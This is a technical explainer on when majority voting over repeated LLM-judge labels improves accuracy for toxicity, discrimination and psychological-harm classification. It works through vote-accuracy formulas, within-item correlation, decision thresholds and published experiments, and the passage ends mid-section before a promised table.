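# Majority voting over repeated LLM judgments: why it helps some classification tasks more than others

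## Repeated judgments, majority votes and the argument about category boundaries

Online platforms, researchers and AI companies use large language models (LLMs) to sort text into categories, for instance to decide whether a comment is toxic or whether a chatbot's reply could hurt the person reading it. An LLM judge is a model prompted to label or score a text against a written criterion. The same judge may label the same comment differently on a second try. A common remedy is to ask several times and keep the majority answer.

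One argument holds that majority voting suits some categories much better than others. According to this argument, voting helps with toxicity, which often shows in recognisable words, but helps little with discrimination and psychological harm, which depend more on context and implied meaning. Ten judgments cost roughly ten times as much as one, so a moderation team would like to know beforehand where the extra judgments improve accuracy.

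### How an LLM judge arrives at a label

A judge receives a single stretch of text as input. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, divide the input into a rubric, background on the task, a question that specifies the form of the answer, the text to classify (the item) and the list of permitted labels. The model continues this text, and the continuation is the label. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, describe this as text completion with a restricted set of endings and warn that the most likely ending may not be the correct label. Researchers check how often it is correct by comparing the judge's labels with reference labels, which usually come from people.

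Studies give LLM judges different questions and answer options. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) gave two Claude models the same question that human raters of news comments had answered. The options were "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", and either of the first two counted as a flag. *DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025) had judges rate chatbot replies on a three-level scale for each of five harms, including discrimination and psychological harm, and then used a threshold to turn each score into a yes or a no.

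When Yue had one of those models, Claude Haiku 5.5, relabel about 60,000 comments in a later batch, 2.4 percent of its flags changed. One cause of such changes lies in the way language models produce text. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the standard formula, in which z is a token's score and T is the sampling temperature:

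$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the top-scoring token. Suppose a judge can answer only "toxic" or "fine", and "toxic" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the answer is "toxic" in 73 percent of calls. The figure is 88 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and 62 percent at 2. So at a temperature of 1, the same model labels the same comment "fine" in about one call in four.

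The ranking of the two labels stays the same at every temperature, so the majority vote over many one-word answers will settle on the label that the judge would have given with the randomness switched off. This may not hold when the judge writes out its reasons first. Each sampled token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one different word near the start can lead to different reasoning and a different label.

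Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, so the software always takes the top-scoring token. Answers can still vary because computers round the numbers they add, which makes the result of a long sum depend very slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. Hydari and Iqbal, drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explain that this can shift the scores by a tiny amount, which can swap the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM judging among the practices that wrongly rely on temperature-zero answers being reproducible.

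### Taking the vote

Repeated sampling means giving the same model the same item and prompt several times, with random sampling on. The majority vote is the label that more than half of the judgments gave. With two labels, an odd number of judgments always produces a majority, but an even number requires a rule for ties. Luo collected 10, 20 or 40 judgments per item at a temperature of 0.7 and counted ties as harmful, which slightly biases the result towards flagging.

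When the judge returns scores, the result can also depend on whether the threshold is applied before or after the scores are combined. For example, suppose the three scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, and the threshold for "harmful" is 0.5. A majority vote on the three yes-or-no results gives "not harmful", but the average score is 0.6, which gives "harmful". Luo voted on the yes-or-no results and reported the average separately.

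A vote among different models, here called a model panel, is a separate procedure from repeated sampling of one model. Camuffo and colleagues distinguish agreement between models, agreement between differently worded prompts, and agreement between samples from one model with one prompt. Models with different training may make different mistakes, which a panel has some chance of outvoting. Repeated samples from one model share their training and prompt, so a good result for a panel is weak evidence about repeated sampling.

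### Where the practice came from

Voting over sampled answers became popular as a way to solve reasoning problems. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) built on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper's method, called self-consistency, samples many such chains for each problem and takes the most frequent final answer, regardless of the steps that led to it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

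Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct chains of thought, even when their steps differ, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote can find the right answer even when a model reaches it only 30 percent of the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered. If the other 70 percent of the calls are spread evenly over ten wrong numbers, each gets only 7 percent of the vote, and the correct number wins easily.

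Researchers later applied the method to labelling text. Camuffo and colleagues include repeated samples in their protocol for coding business documents, and Luo applied voting to harmful chatbot replies. Much of the original reasoning does not hold for labelling. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the wrong calls all give the same label instead of being spread over several. If a judge is right in only 30 percent of its calls about a comment, the majority vote on that comment will nearly always be wrong. Labels also do not always have an undisputed right answer, as sums do. Fang and colleagues note that human annotators will inevitably disagree on highly subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

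### Toxicity, discrimination and psychological harm

A widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity detector. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. "Only an idiot would believe this" is a mild example that most readers would recognize from the word "idiot" alone.

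Luo defines discriminatory text as text that conveys, implies or reinforces unfair treatment, prejudice or harmful stereotypes about people on the basis of protected characteristics. Such text need not contain rude words. For example, "We were hoping for someone younger" may well be discrimination when an applicant for an office job is told it, but it is not when a director says it while casting the part of a child.

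Psychological harm covers replies that cause distress, damage mental well-being or threaten a person's sense of self-worth. The reply "Most people would be over it by now" could do that to someone in mourning, but it is small talk to someone with a cold.

These examples suit the argument better than some others would. "Great work, as always" contains only praise, but it is an insult when posted under the announcement of a failed project. *FFT* (2023), a test of harmful output from language models, separates toxicity in the words themselves from toxicity that a harmless statement acquires in context, and treats the second as harder to detect. Toxicity therefore has a lexical boundary, one that the words can mostly decide, in many cases but not all.

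### The argument and what it needs

Luo argues, in one sentence on the voting results for the five harms, that combining repeated judgments helps most when a category's boundaries are lexically well defined rather than "highly context-dependent". The only source cited there is Gehman and colleagues, who had language models continue 100,000 sentence openings from the web and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. They drew up to 25 continuations for each opening, but these were repeated samples of the text to be scored, and the main experiments contain no vote over repeated judgments of one text. The paper does observe that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords, slurs and similar cues. This hints at how detectors work, but the claim about voting remains a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

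Spelled out, the hypothesis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A majority vote removes random error, which changes from one judgment of an item to the next, and leaves shared error, which most judgments of that item repeat.
2. Where the words of a text settle its category, an LLM judge's errors are mostly random.
3. Where context settles the category, the judge's errors are mostly shared.
4. So voting gains more accuracy where the words settle the category.

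Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but it requires that the judge's answers vary between calls, since a vote over identical answers changes nothing, and that the right label come up in more than half of the calls about an item. The accuracy of single calls doesn't show whether a judge meets these conditions. A judge that is right in 80 percent of its calls about every comment gains a great deal from a vote. A judge that is always right about four comments in five and always wrong about the fifth has the same accuracy but gains nothing.

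The argument depends much more on premise 2, which assumes that a clear verbal signal makes the judge lean towards the correct label, so that its mistakes come from random variation between calls. That is plausible for a borderline insult, but less so where the model has learned a false association with a word. Yue found that Claude Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but labelled the same sentence with "they" in place of "you" not toxic. Although the cue is lexical, this kind of tendency is in the model itself, so calling it again does not remove the tendency.

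Premise 3 is true only if missing context pushes the judge in the same direction on every call. If the prompt leaves out who is speaking, for example, the model's answers may reflect the most ordinary situation each time and so repeat one mistake. But missing context could also leave the two labels with nearly equal scores, and then the answers would vary a lot. Fang and colleagues warn that even the best models struggle when a category depends on knowledge that the text does not contain. Their warning is a reason to expect more errors in such categories, but not to expect the same error every time.

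Even if all three premises are true, they aren't enough to establish the conclusion, because the gain from voting depends on the amount of random error, not its share of all errors. Suppose a judge gets 4 percent of its toxicity calls wrong, and three quarters of those errors are random. Voting can then recover about 3 percentage points. If the same judge gets 30 percent of its discrimination calls wrong, and only a third of those errors are random, voting could recover about 10 points. The errors in this example are of the kinds that premises 2 and 3 describe, but voting still helps more on discrimination.

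A fair test would also hold everything else constant, including the model, the prompt, the number of calls and the temperature. Luo's single judgments ran at a temperature of zero and the votes at 0.7, so they differ in temperature as well as in whether voting was used.

The measured gain from voting could differ for two other reasons, even if the kind of error is the same. Categories with clear boundaries may have too few errors left for a vote to remove. Where people are unsure of the right label, the reference labels may mark some correct answers as wrong, which would hide a real gain from voting.

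## What a majority vote can and cannot correct

Two judges with the same single-call accuracy can gain very different amounts from a majority vote. The gain depends on each item's success probability, q, which is the chance that one call about that item returns the reference label.

### One item

Suppose a judge labels an item three times, and each call has the same chance q of being right whatever the other calls returned. All three calls are right with probability q³. Exactly two are right with probability 3q²(1 − q), because the one wrong call can come first, second or third. The majority is right in either case, so its chance of being right is

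$$P_3(q) = q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

For any odd number of calls k, the same reasoning gives a sum over every number j of right calls that makes a majority:

$$P_k(q) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} q^j (1-q)^{k-j}$$

Three votes raise the chance of a right label from 80 to 89.6 percent if q is 0.8, but lower it from 35 to about 28 percent if q is 0.35. Subtracting q from the three-vote formula gives the change in accuracy, q(1 − q)(2q − 1), which is positive when q is above one half and negative below it. The change peaks at about 0.096, when q is near 0.79, so three votes can never add more than about 9.6 percentage points to accuracy, whether on one item or on average over many.

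Further calls push the item in the same direction. Two extra calls matter only if a single vote separated the two labels before them. Two right calls then overturn a narrow wrong majority, and two wrong calls overturn a narrow right one. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the net effect of going from 2n + 1 calls to 2n + 3:

$$P_{2n+3}(q) - P_{2n+1}(q) = \binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[q(1-q)]^{n+1}\,(2q-1)$$

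Only the last factor can be negative, so the sign again depends on whether q is above or below one half. With enough calls, an item with q above one half is almost certain to get the right label, and an item with q below one half is almost certain to get the wrong one. An item with q at exactly one half keeps an even chance of either. The steps shrink quickly when q is near 0 or 1 and slowly when it is near one half, so items with q close to one half need the most votes to settle.

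If a coin toss settles ties, an even number of calls wastes one of them. Ten votes, for example, are exactly as accurate as nine. Luo's *DialogGuard* instead counted ties as harmful. Under that rule, a tenth call can change the result only from not harmful to harmful.

### Three judges with the same single-call accuracy

Over a whole set of items, the accuracy of voting is the average of P_k(q). Plotted against the number of calls, it forms the vote-accuracy curve. Since each item ends up right or wrong according to its side of one half, the end of the curve is easy to state:

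$$V_\infty = \Pr(q > \tfrac{1}{2}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(q = \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Single-call accuracy does not determine this limit. Consider three populations of items, each of which a judge labels with 80 percent accuracy when asked once:

- In population A, every item has a q of 0.8.
- In population B, the judge is always right about 80 percent of the items and always wrong about the other 20 percent.
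- In population C, 75 percent of the items have a q of 0.95, and the remaining 25 percent have a q of 0.35.

| Number of votes | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.800 | 0.808 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.800 | 0.787 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.750 |

In population C, three votes raise accuracy slightly, seven return it almost exactly to the single-vote level, and more than seven make it worse than a single vote. The easy items improve quickly and then have little left to gain. At a q of 0.95, three votes already give 99.3 percent accuracy. The hard items have a q closer to one half, so their accuracy keeps falling over many more votes.

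In the limit, voting corrects the 5 percent of calls that were wrong on the easy three quarters, which raises overall accuracy by 3.75 points. On the hard quarter, it loses the 35 percent of calls that were right, which lowers overall accuracy by 8.75 points. The net change is a loss of 5 points.

This complicates the first premise of the argument about category boundaries, that a vote removes random error and leaves shared error alone. A vote also removes answers that were right by chance. Voting lowers accuracy on the hard items in population C, even though the judge changes its answer on them often, which looks like the random error that voting should remove.

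### Rising and falling accuracy in practice

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) described this pattern before Liu in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. They had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions up to 1,000 times each and found that, on several datasets, the accuracy of the vote first rose and then fell. In one dataset, AVeriTeC, the model had to assign one of four verdicts to each of 500 factual claims. On one claim where more calls made the vote more accurate, the model gave the right verdict 67 percent of the time. On another where more calls made the vote less accurate, it gave the right verdict 34 percent of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56 percent of the time.

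Chen and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a mixture of easy and hard questions. For two possible answers, with a share α of easy items at success probability p₁ and the rest at p₂, they derive the best number of calls in cases where accuracy rises and then falls:

$$K^* = \frac{2\,\log\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\!\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}$$

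For population C, this comes to 2.8, or three calls in practice, which matches the table. The formula is hard to use on a real dataset because items rarely fall into two neat groups.

With more varied groups, the accuracy curve can take almost any shape. Liu's paper constructs five populations, all with a single-call accuracy of 75 percent. One stays at 75 percent, one falls quickly towards 67 percent, one rises for a while before sinking to 70 percent, and one dips until the fifth call and then climbs to 79 percent. The last rises to 100 percent, but so slowly that 101 calls add less than five points, because about half of its items have a q of 0.51. A trial with three and five votes could therefore easily mislead someone about the accuracy with twenty.

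Majority voting can raise average accuracy slightly while lowering accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models each answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. The vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because a minority of questions improved a great deal. These were hard multiple-choice questions and the models were weak, so the share of questions that got worse is probably far higher than it would be for a competent judge deciding whether a comment is toxic.

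*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to labelling harmful text. LLM judges read a research report or a record of an AI coding session and decided, yes or no, whether it met one written requirement. Repeated votes by one judge improved the scores on both kinds of material, and more so on the coding sessions.

Most of the improvement came within three to five votes, and scores changed little after that. Peng and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors the judge makes consistently, which more votes cannot correct. If they are right, some requirements are like the items in population A, where voting corrects errors, and others are like the items in population B that the judge always gets wrong.

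A lopsided vote shows that q is far from one half, but not whether it is above or below. On the questions where the 64 answers agreed most, Bahuguna found that Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time. Llama's was right 28.6 percent of the time, which was worse than on the questions where its answers agreed least. A researcher therefore needs some items with known labels to find out whether voting helps.

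### What two calls per item reveal

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows how much a researcher can learn by asking a judge twice about each item in a labelled sample and recording how many of the two answers were right. The sample can be modest in size.

Write μ for single-call accuracy, the average of q. A call scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the variance of the score is μ(1 − μ). That variance splits into two parts:

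$$\mu(1-\mu) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first part comes from differences between items, some of which the judge finds easier than others. The second comes from differences between calls about the same item. The within-item correlation ρ is the first part as a share of the total:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

When ρ is 0, every item has the same q, as in population A. When ρ is 1, each item is either always right or always wrong, as in population B. Population C has a ρ of 0.42.

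Two calls per item are enough to estimate both μ and ρ. The share of all calls that were right gives μ. The share of items on which the two calls disagreed is twice the second part of the variance, and ρ follows from that. Many different populations can share the same μ and ρ, however, so the two numbers don't fix the vote-accuracy curve. Liu instead finds the lowest and highest three-vote accuracy that any population with those values could have. With s = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), which is half the rate of disagreement, they are

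$$\text{lowest} = \mu + s\,[\,2\mu(1-\rho) - 1\,]$$

$$\text{highest} = \mu + s\,[\,2\mu + 2\rho(1-\mu) - 1\,]$$

For population C, the results of two calls imply that the accuracy of a three-vote majority must be between 79.3 and 87.1 percent. The true figure is 81.5 percent. This range is too wide to show whether voting improves accuracy. The range is much wider for large numbers of votes, where Liu's corresponding formulas allow anything from 61.5 to 98.5 percent.

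If single calls are right more than half of the time, the lowest possible accuracy of a three-vote majority is above the single-call accuracy μ exactly when ρ, the correlation between calls on the same item, is below 1 − 1/(2μ). Liu turns this into a counting test that uses two calls per item. Three votes are certain to help if items with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as items with two wrong answers.

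A judge passes the test if, among the cases its first call got wrong, its second call is right more than half the time. The second call is right in 80 percent of these cases in population A and in none in population B. In population C it is right in 46 percent, which narrowly fails the test, even though three votes do help there. A judge that passes the test will gain from three votes, but one that fails may or may not.

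The guarantee applies to the true proportions, so a small sample needs a margin for chance. It also assumes that repeated calls are independent once the item is fixed. A service that caches answers and returns them for repeated requests would break that assumption and make the judge look perfectly consistent. Liu simulated such a cache on 128 mathematics problems by repeating each fresh answer three times. The first two calls then always agreed, and the method's prediction was off by up to 0.78 points.

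### The QNLI and QQP experiments

Liu applied the method to QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, where it decides whether two questions are duplicates. Neither task involves harmful text, but both require a yes-or-no decision, as moderation does. Three small open models labelled 8,192 items per task, five times each, at three sampling temperatures.

| Model and temperature | QNLI, one call (%) | QNLI, gain from five votes (points) | QQP, one call (%) | QQP, gain from five votes (points) |
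|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, 0.2 | 80.73 | +0.08 | 65.34 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 1.0 | 78.11 | +2.03 | 62.16 | +1.92 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 2.0 | 75.49 | +2.47 | 60.15 | +2.57 |
| Phi-4-mini, 0.2 | 82.96 | +0.08 | 70.63 | −0.10 |
| Phi-4-mini, 1.0 | 81.49 | +1.21 | 70.62 | −0.02 |
| Phi-4-mini, 2.0 | 80.19 | +1.98 | 70.95 | +0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.2 | 84.16 | −0.03 | 81.16 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1.0 | 84.06 | +0.17 | 81.20 | −0.01 |
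| Qwen2.5-7B, 2.0 | 83.86 | +0.14 | 80.93 | +0.04 |

The gains from voting are small, and close to zero in half of the settings. Accuracy alone does not explain which settings gain. On QQP, Llama at the lowest temperature misclassified about a third of the items, but voting did not improve its accuracy because it tended to repeat its mistakes.

Llama gained more from voting at higher temperatures, but it started from a lower accuracy. On QQP at a temperature of 2.0, five votes brought it to about 62.7 percent, still below the 65.3 percent it reached with one call at 0.2. The same was true on QNLI. Much of the gain came from correcting errors that the extra randomness had introduced. Comparisons like the one in *DialogGuard*, where the votes ran at a higher temperature than the single judgments, measure the combined effect of voting and the temperature change, which could be positive or negative.

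For Qwen on QNLI at 0.2, two calls were enough to rule out a worthwhile gain from voting. They disagreed on 51 of the 8,192 items and were both wrong on 1,272. A majority vote of three can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two calls disagree, so the limit here is about 0.3 points. After allowing for sampling error and for having examined 18 settings, Liu puts the largest possible gain below half a point.

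Liu then chose two new settings in which voting looked promising and tested them on fresh items. In the first, Llama compared longer pairs of questions from QQP at a temperature of 2.0. In the second, Phi-4-mini did QNLI at the same temperature, and each call used one of eight wordings of the question, chosen at random. Each setting had 6,144 draws of items.

Llama gave exactly one right answer on 2,310 draws and two wrong answers on 966. The first number is more than twice the second, so the setting passes. For Phi the counts were 1,770 and 709, so it passes too. After allowing a margin for chance, the guaranteed gains were at least 0.70 points for Llama and 0.72 for Phi. A third call on 1,024 of the draws showed actual gains of 3.22 and 4.65 points, well above those minimums.

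Voting can raise accuracy and still do worse than asking a plain question once. On the same 1,024 QNLI draws, three votes raised Phi's accuracy from 76.5 to 81.15 percent. Asking the model a plain version of the question once gave 84.28 percent. The eight wordings and the high temperature had caused errors, and voting removed only some of them.

Voting can also change which of two judges is more accurate. On the main QNLI items, Phi at a temperature of 2.0 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at 0.2 when each answered once. After five votes, Phi was 1.04 points ahead. Anyone who plans to use voting should therefore compare candidate judges after voting, although in this example Phi at 0.2, asked once, beat both.

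### More than two labels

Everything so far assumes two labels. With three or more, q no longer determines the result, as Liu proves in a paper on the shape of the curve. The right label can win even if it comes up in fewer than half of the calls, provided the wrong votes are split among the other labels.

When a judge uses a graded scale, the result of a majority vote can depend on whether the labels are merged before or after the vote. Yue, for example, counted both "toxic" and "very toxic" as flags. Suppose a judge on that scale labels a comment "not toxic" in 40 percent of calls, "toxic" in 30 percent and "very toxic" in 30 percent. A vote among the original labels will settle on "not toxic". If the researcher first converts each answer to flag or no flag, 60 percent of the votes are flags and the comment counts as toxic. Researchers who report a majority vote on a graded scale therefore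 need to say which procedure they used.

### How many flags should it take?

A majority vote is only one way to combine repeated judgments. A moderation team that collects five judgments per post might act on a single flag if it is worried about missing something dangerous, or require all five if it is worried about deleting innocent posts.

If a judge flags a harmful text in 30 percent of its calls, a majority vote over five calls catches it 16 percent of the time, while a rule that acts on any flag among the five catches it 83 percent of the time. If the judge flags a benign text in 10 percent of its calls, the majority vote wrongly flags it 0.9 percent of the time and the any-flag rule 41 percent of the time.

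The any-flag rule can therefore catch harmful texts that a single call flags less than half the time, which a majority vote misses. But with enough calls, it will flag any text that has a nonzero chance of being flagged on each call, so it cannot separate these harmful texts from benign texts that are flagged only occasionally.

Which rule is better depends on the measure. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that get a flag. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

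$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful and 900 benign, with the flag rates just given. On average, the rules perform as follows:

| Rule | Harmful texts flagged | Benign texts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 30 | 90 | 25% | 30% | 0.27 | 84.0% |
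| At least one flag in five | 83 | 369 | 18% | 83% | 0.30 | 61.5% |
| At least two flags in five | 47 | 73 | 39% | 47% | 0.43 | 87.4% |
| At least three flags in five (majority) | 16 | 8 | 68% | 16% | 0.26 | 90.9% |

Compared with a single call, the majority vote raises accuracy by nearly seven points but slightly lowers F1, so whether voting appears to help this judge depends on the metric. Neither result is very informative here, because a judge that never flagged anything would be 90 percent accurate, and the best F1 comes from a rule other than a single call or a majority vote.

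A theorem explains why maximising F1 in the example takes fewer flags than a majority. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can achieve. Since F1 never exceeds 1, this cutoff is never above one half, and for a weak classifier it is much lower. In the example the highest F1 is 0.43, so the rule should flag any text whose chance of being harmful is above about 21 percent. A text with one flag out of five has an 11 percent chance of being harmful, rising to 32 percent with two flags and 64 percent with three. Maximising F1 therefore takes two flags, while maximising accuracy, which has a cutoff of one half, takes three.

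Most published comparisons of strict and lenient voting rules use panels of different models. The same arithmetic applies to repeated samples from one model, but the effects may differ in size. *DialogGuard*'s tie rule is mildly lenient, since five flags out of ten judgments are enough to decide the result.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs as pass or fail. Requiring all three to pass a proof, instead of two, raised precision by 11.1 points and lowered recall by 13.5. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes an earlier project that used a more lenient rule to select research papers for a review, keeping a paper if any of several models selected it. Recall rose and precision fell, as expected when each paper has several chances to be included.

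A majority vote doesn't always involve this trade-off. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) tested a panel of three language models on content that might break a platform's rules. The majority found more of the violations than single models did and wrongly flagged less of the acceptable content. The formula for one item predicts this result if most violations are flagged in more than half of the judgments and most acceptable posts in fewer than half. Precision and recall move in opposite directions when many harmful texts are flagged in fewer than half of the judgments, as all of them are in the example with 1,000 texts.

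The vote gain also depends on the share of harmful texts in the test set. If half of the 1,000 texts in that example were harmful instead of a tenth, with the flag rates still at 30 percent for harmful texts and 10 percent for benign ones, a single call would be 60 percent accurate and the majority of five about 58 percent. The vote gain would fall from plus seven points to minus two, although the judge would treat each text exactly as before. If a toxicity test set and a discrimination test set contain different shares of harmful texts, their vote gains can therefore differ for this reason alone, whatever kind of boundary the two categories have.

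## How much one model's repeated judgments vary

Across a whole set of items, repeated answers about the same item can be far from independent, even if calls about each item are independent once its q is fixed. A judge that has mislabelled a comment once is more likely to mislabel it again. The within-item correlation ρ measures this tendency, and recent measurements put it well above zero.

### What ten judgments are worth

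Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged 250 items from VerifyBench, a collection of reasoning questions with candidate answers, deciding whether each candidate answer agreed with the reference answer. Human annotators had already judged the same items.

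Every model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7. The first was the benchmark's own prompt. The second also asked the model to rate the item's difficulty. The third left out the reference answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself before judging.

For 150 of the items, taken from a balanced split in which half the candidate answers are right, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93 across all combinations of model and prompt. Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for right and wrong candidate answers, so a judge that is less accurate on one kind doesn't appear more repetitive than it is.

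A correlation this high greatly reduces what extra calls can add. If one judgment has variance σ², the average of N independent judgments has variance σ²/N. When every pair of judgments has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. Dividing N by this factor gives the effective number of judgments, which is how many independent judgments would give an equally precise average:

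$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Ten repeated judgments are equivalent to ten independent ones when ρ is 0, and to only one when ρ is 1. For values of ρ in between, the effective number of judgments rises with N but never exceeds 1/ρ, because more calls average out the variation between calls but don't change the judge's tendency on that item.

Qwen3-8B had a ρ of 0.711 with the benchmark's own prompt. The design effect for ten judgments is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.711, or about 7.4, so ten judgments are worth 10/7.4, or about 1.35, independent ones. Three judgments are worth 1.24 independent ones, twenty are worth 1.38, and no number of judgments is worth more than 1.41.

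Over the whole balanced split, ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Including the 100 items from a harder split, the estimated limit for any number of repeated judgments ranged from 1.04 to 3.13 independent ones. These limits are extrapolations, since no model judged an item more than ten times under one prompt. Model size did not predict how strongly a model's repeated judgments were correlated. With the benchmark's own prompt, the most repetitive judge was the smallest model, and the second most repetitive had 26 billion parameters.

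The models' own difficulty ratings also explained little of the excess variation between items. Models made somewhat more errors on items they rated as harder, but accounting for the ratings removed at most 35 percent of that variation, and less than 15 percent for most models.

### From correlation to vote gain

The effective number describes the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a vote. Zhang and Martinez simulated how the two are related. In their simulation, 30 percent of items are truly positive, and the judge wrongly accepts 15 percent of the negatives and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the positives. A single call is therefore right about 86.5 percent of the time, regardless of the correlation between calls.

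| ρ | Accuracy of one call | Accuracy of a majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.863 | 0.996 |
| 0.25 | 0.865 | 0.927 |
| 0.50 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| 0.75 | 0.862 | 0.867 |
| 0.90 | 0.865 | 0.865 |

Even a ρ of 0.25 removes more than half of the gain from voting. At 0.50, the lowest value on the balanced split, ten votes add about two points, and at 0.90 they add nothing.

The simulation assumes that q follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. When ρ is 0.5 or higher, the distribution is U-shaped, with most items near 0 or 1. Real judges may have a different pattern, and Liu's bounds for three votes allow for this. For Qwen3-8B, which was right in about 91 percent of its calls and had a ρ of 0.711, the bounds on the effect of three votes range from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 2.2.

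VerifyBench tests answer checking, not harm judgments, and Zhang and Martinez do not claim that their values carry over to other tasks or to proprietary models. Their result is still some evidence against the idea that repeated errors occur only with vague, context-dependent categories. The judges often repeated their errors, even though whether an answer matches a reference is usually clear. A few of the human labels were hard to adjudicate, which may have raised ρ a little, since a judge that is right on every call about a mislabelled item is counted as wrong every time.

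### The same judge can have different correlations

A model's ρ depends on which items are in the test set, because ρ is the variance of q between items divided by the total variance. A value measured on one test set therefore may not hold for another. If a judge has a q of 0.8 on each of 100 comments, its ρ is 0. Adding 100 comments on which its q is 0.2 raises ρ to 0.36, even though its q on the first 100 is unchanged.

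*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same problem with a related statistic. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten elements, and Zhu calculated a standard coefficient for how consistently the elements ranked the answers. The coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7 percent, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu's coefficient compares checklist elements, not repeated calls, but like ρ, it depends on how much the items differ.

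So if a judge had a higher ρ on discrimination than on toxicity, the cause might be the choice of texts. A toxicity set of mostly obvious insults and small talk would give different results from one full of borderline sarcasm, even with the same model and definition.

Sampling temperature also affects how much a judge's scores vary, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, gives a rough measure of the effect. Eleven judges scored essays repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 and again at zero. Between 38 and 100 percent of the variation among repeated scores came from using 0.7 rather than zero. The judges' severity, their tendency to score too high or too low overall, hardly changed. The average shift was at most 9 points on a scale of 1,000. The audit concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". A researcher can therefore make a judge's scores more or less varied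 by changing the temperature, with little effect on the bias that remains after voting.

### A few items cause most of the changes

In practice, most verdicts are steady and a minority change often, though an average rate of disagreement can suggest that every verdict is slightly shaky. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four judges compared pairs of chatbot answers ten times each at a temperature of zero, and could prefer either answer or call a tie. The table covers 5,000 comparisons per judge from the benchmark Arena-Hard. For the Claude models, the middle column is the first figure divided by the last.

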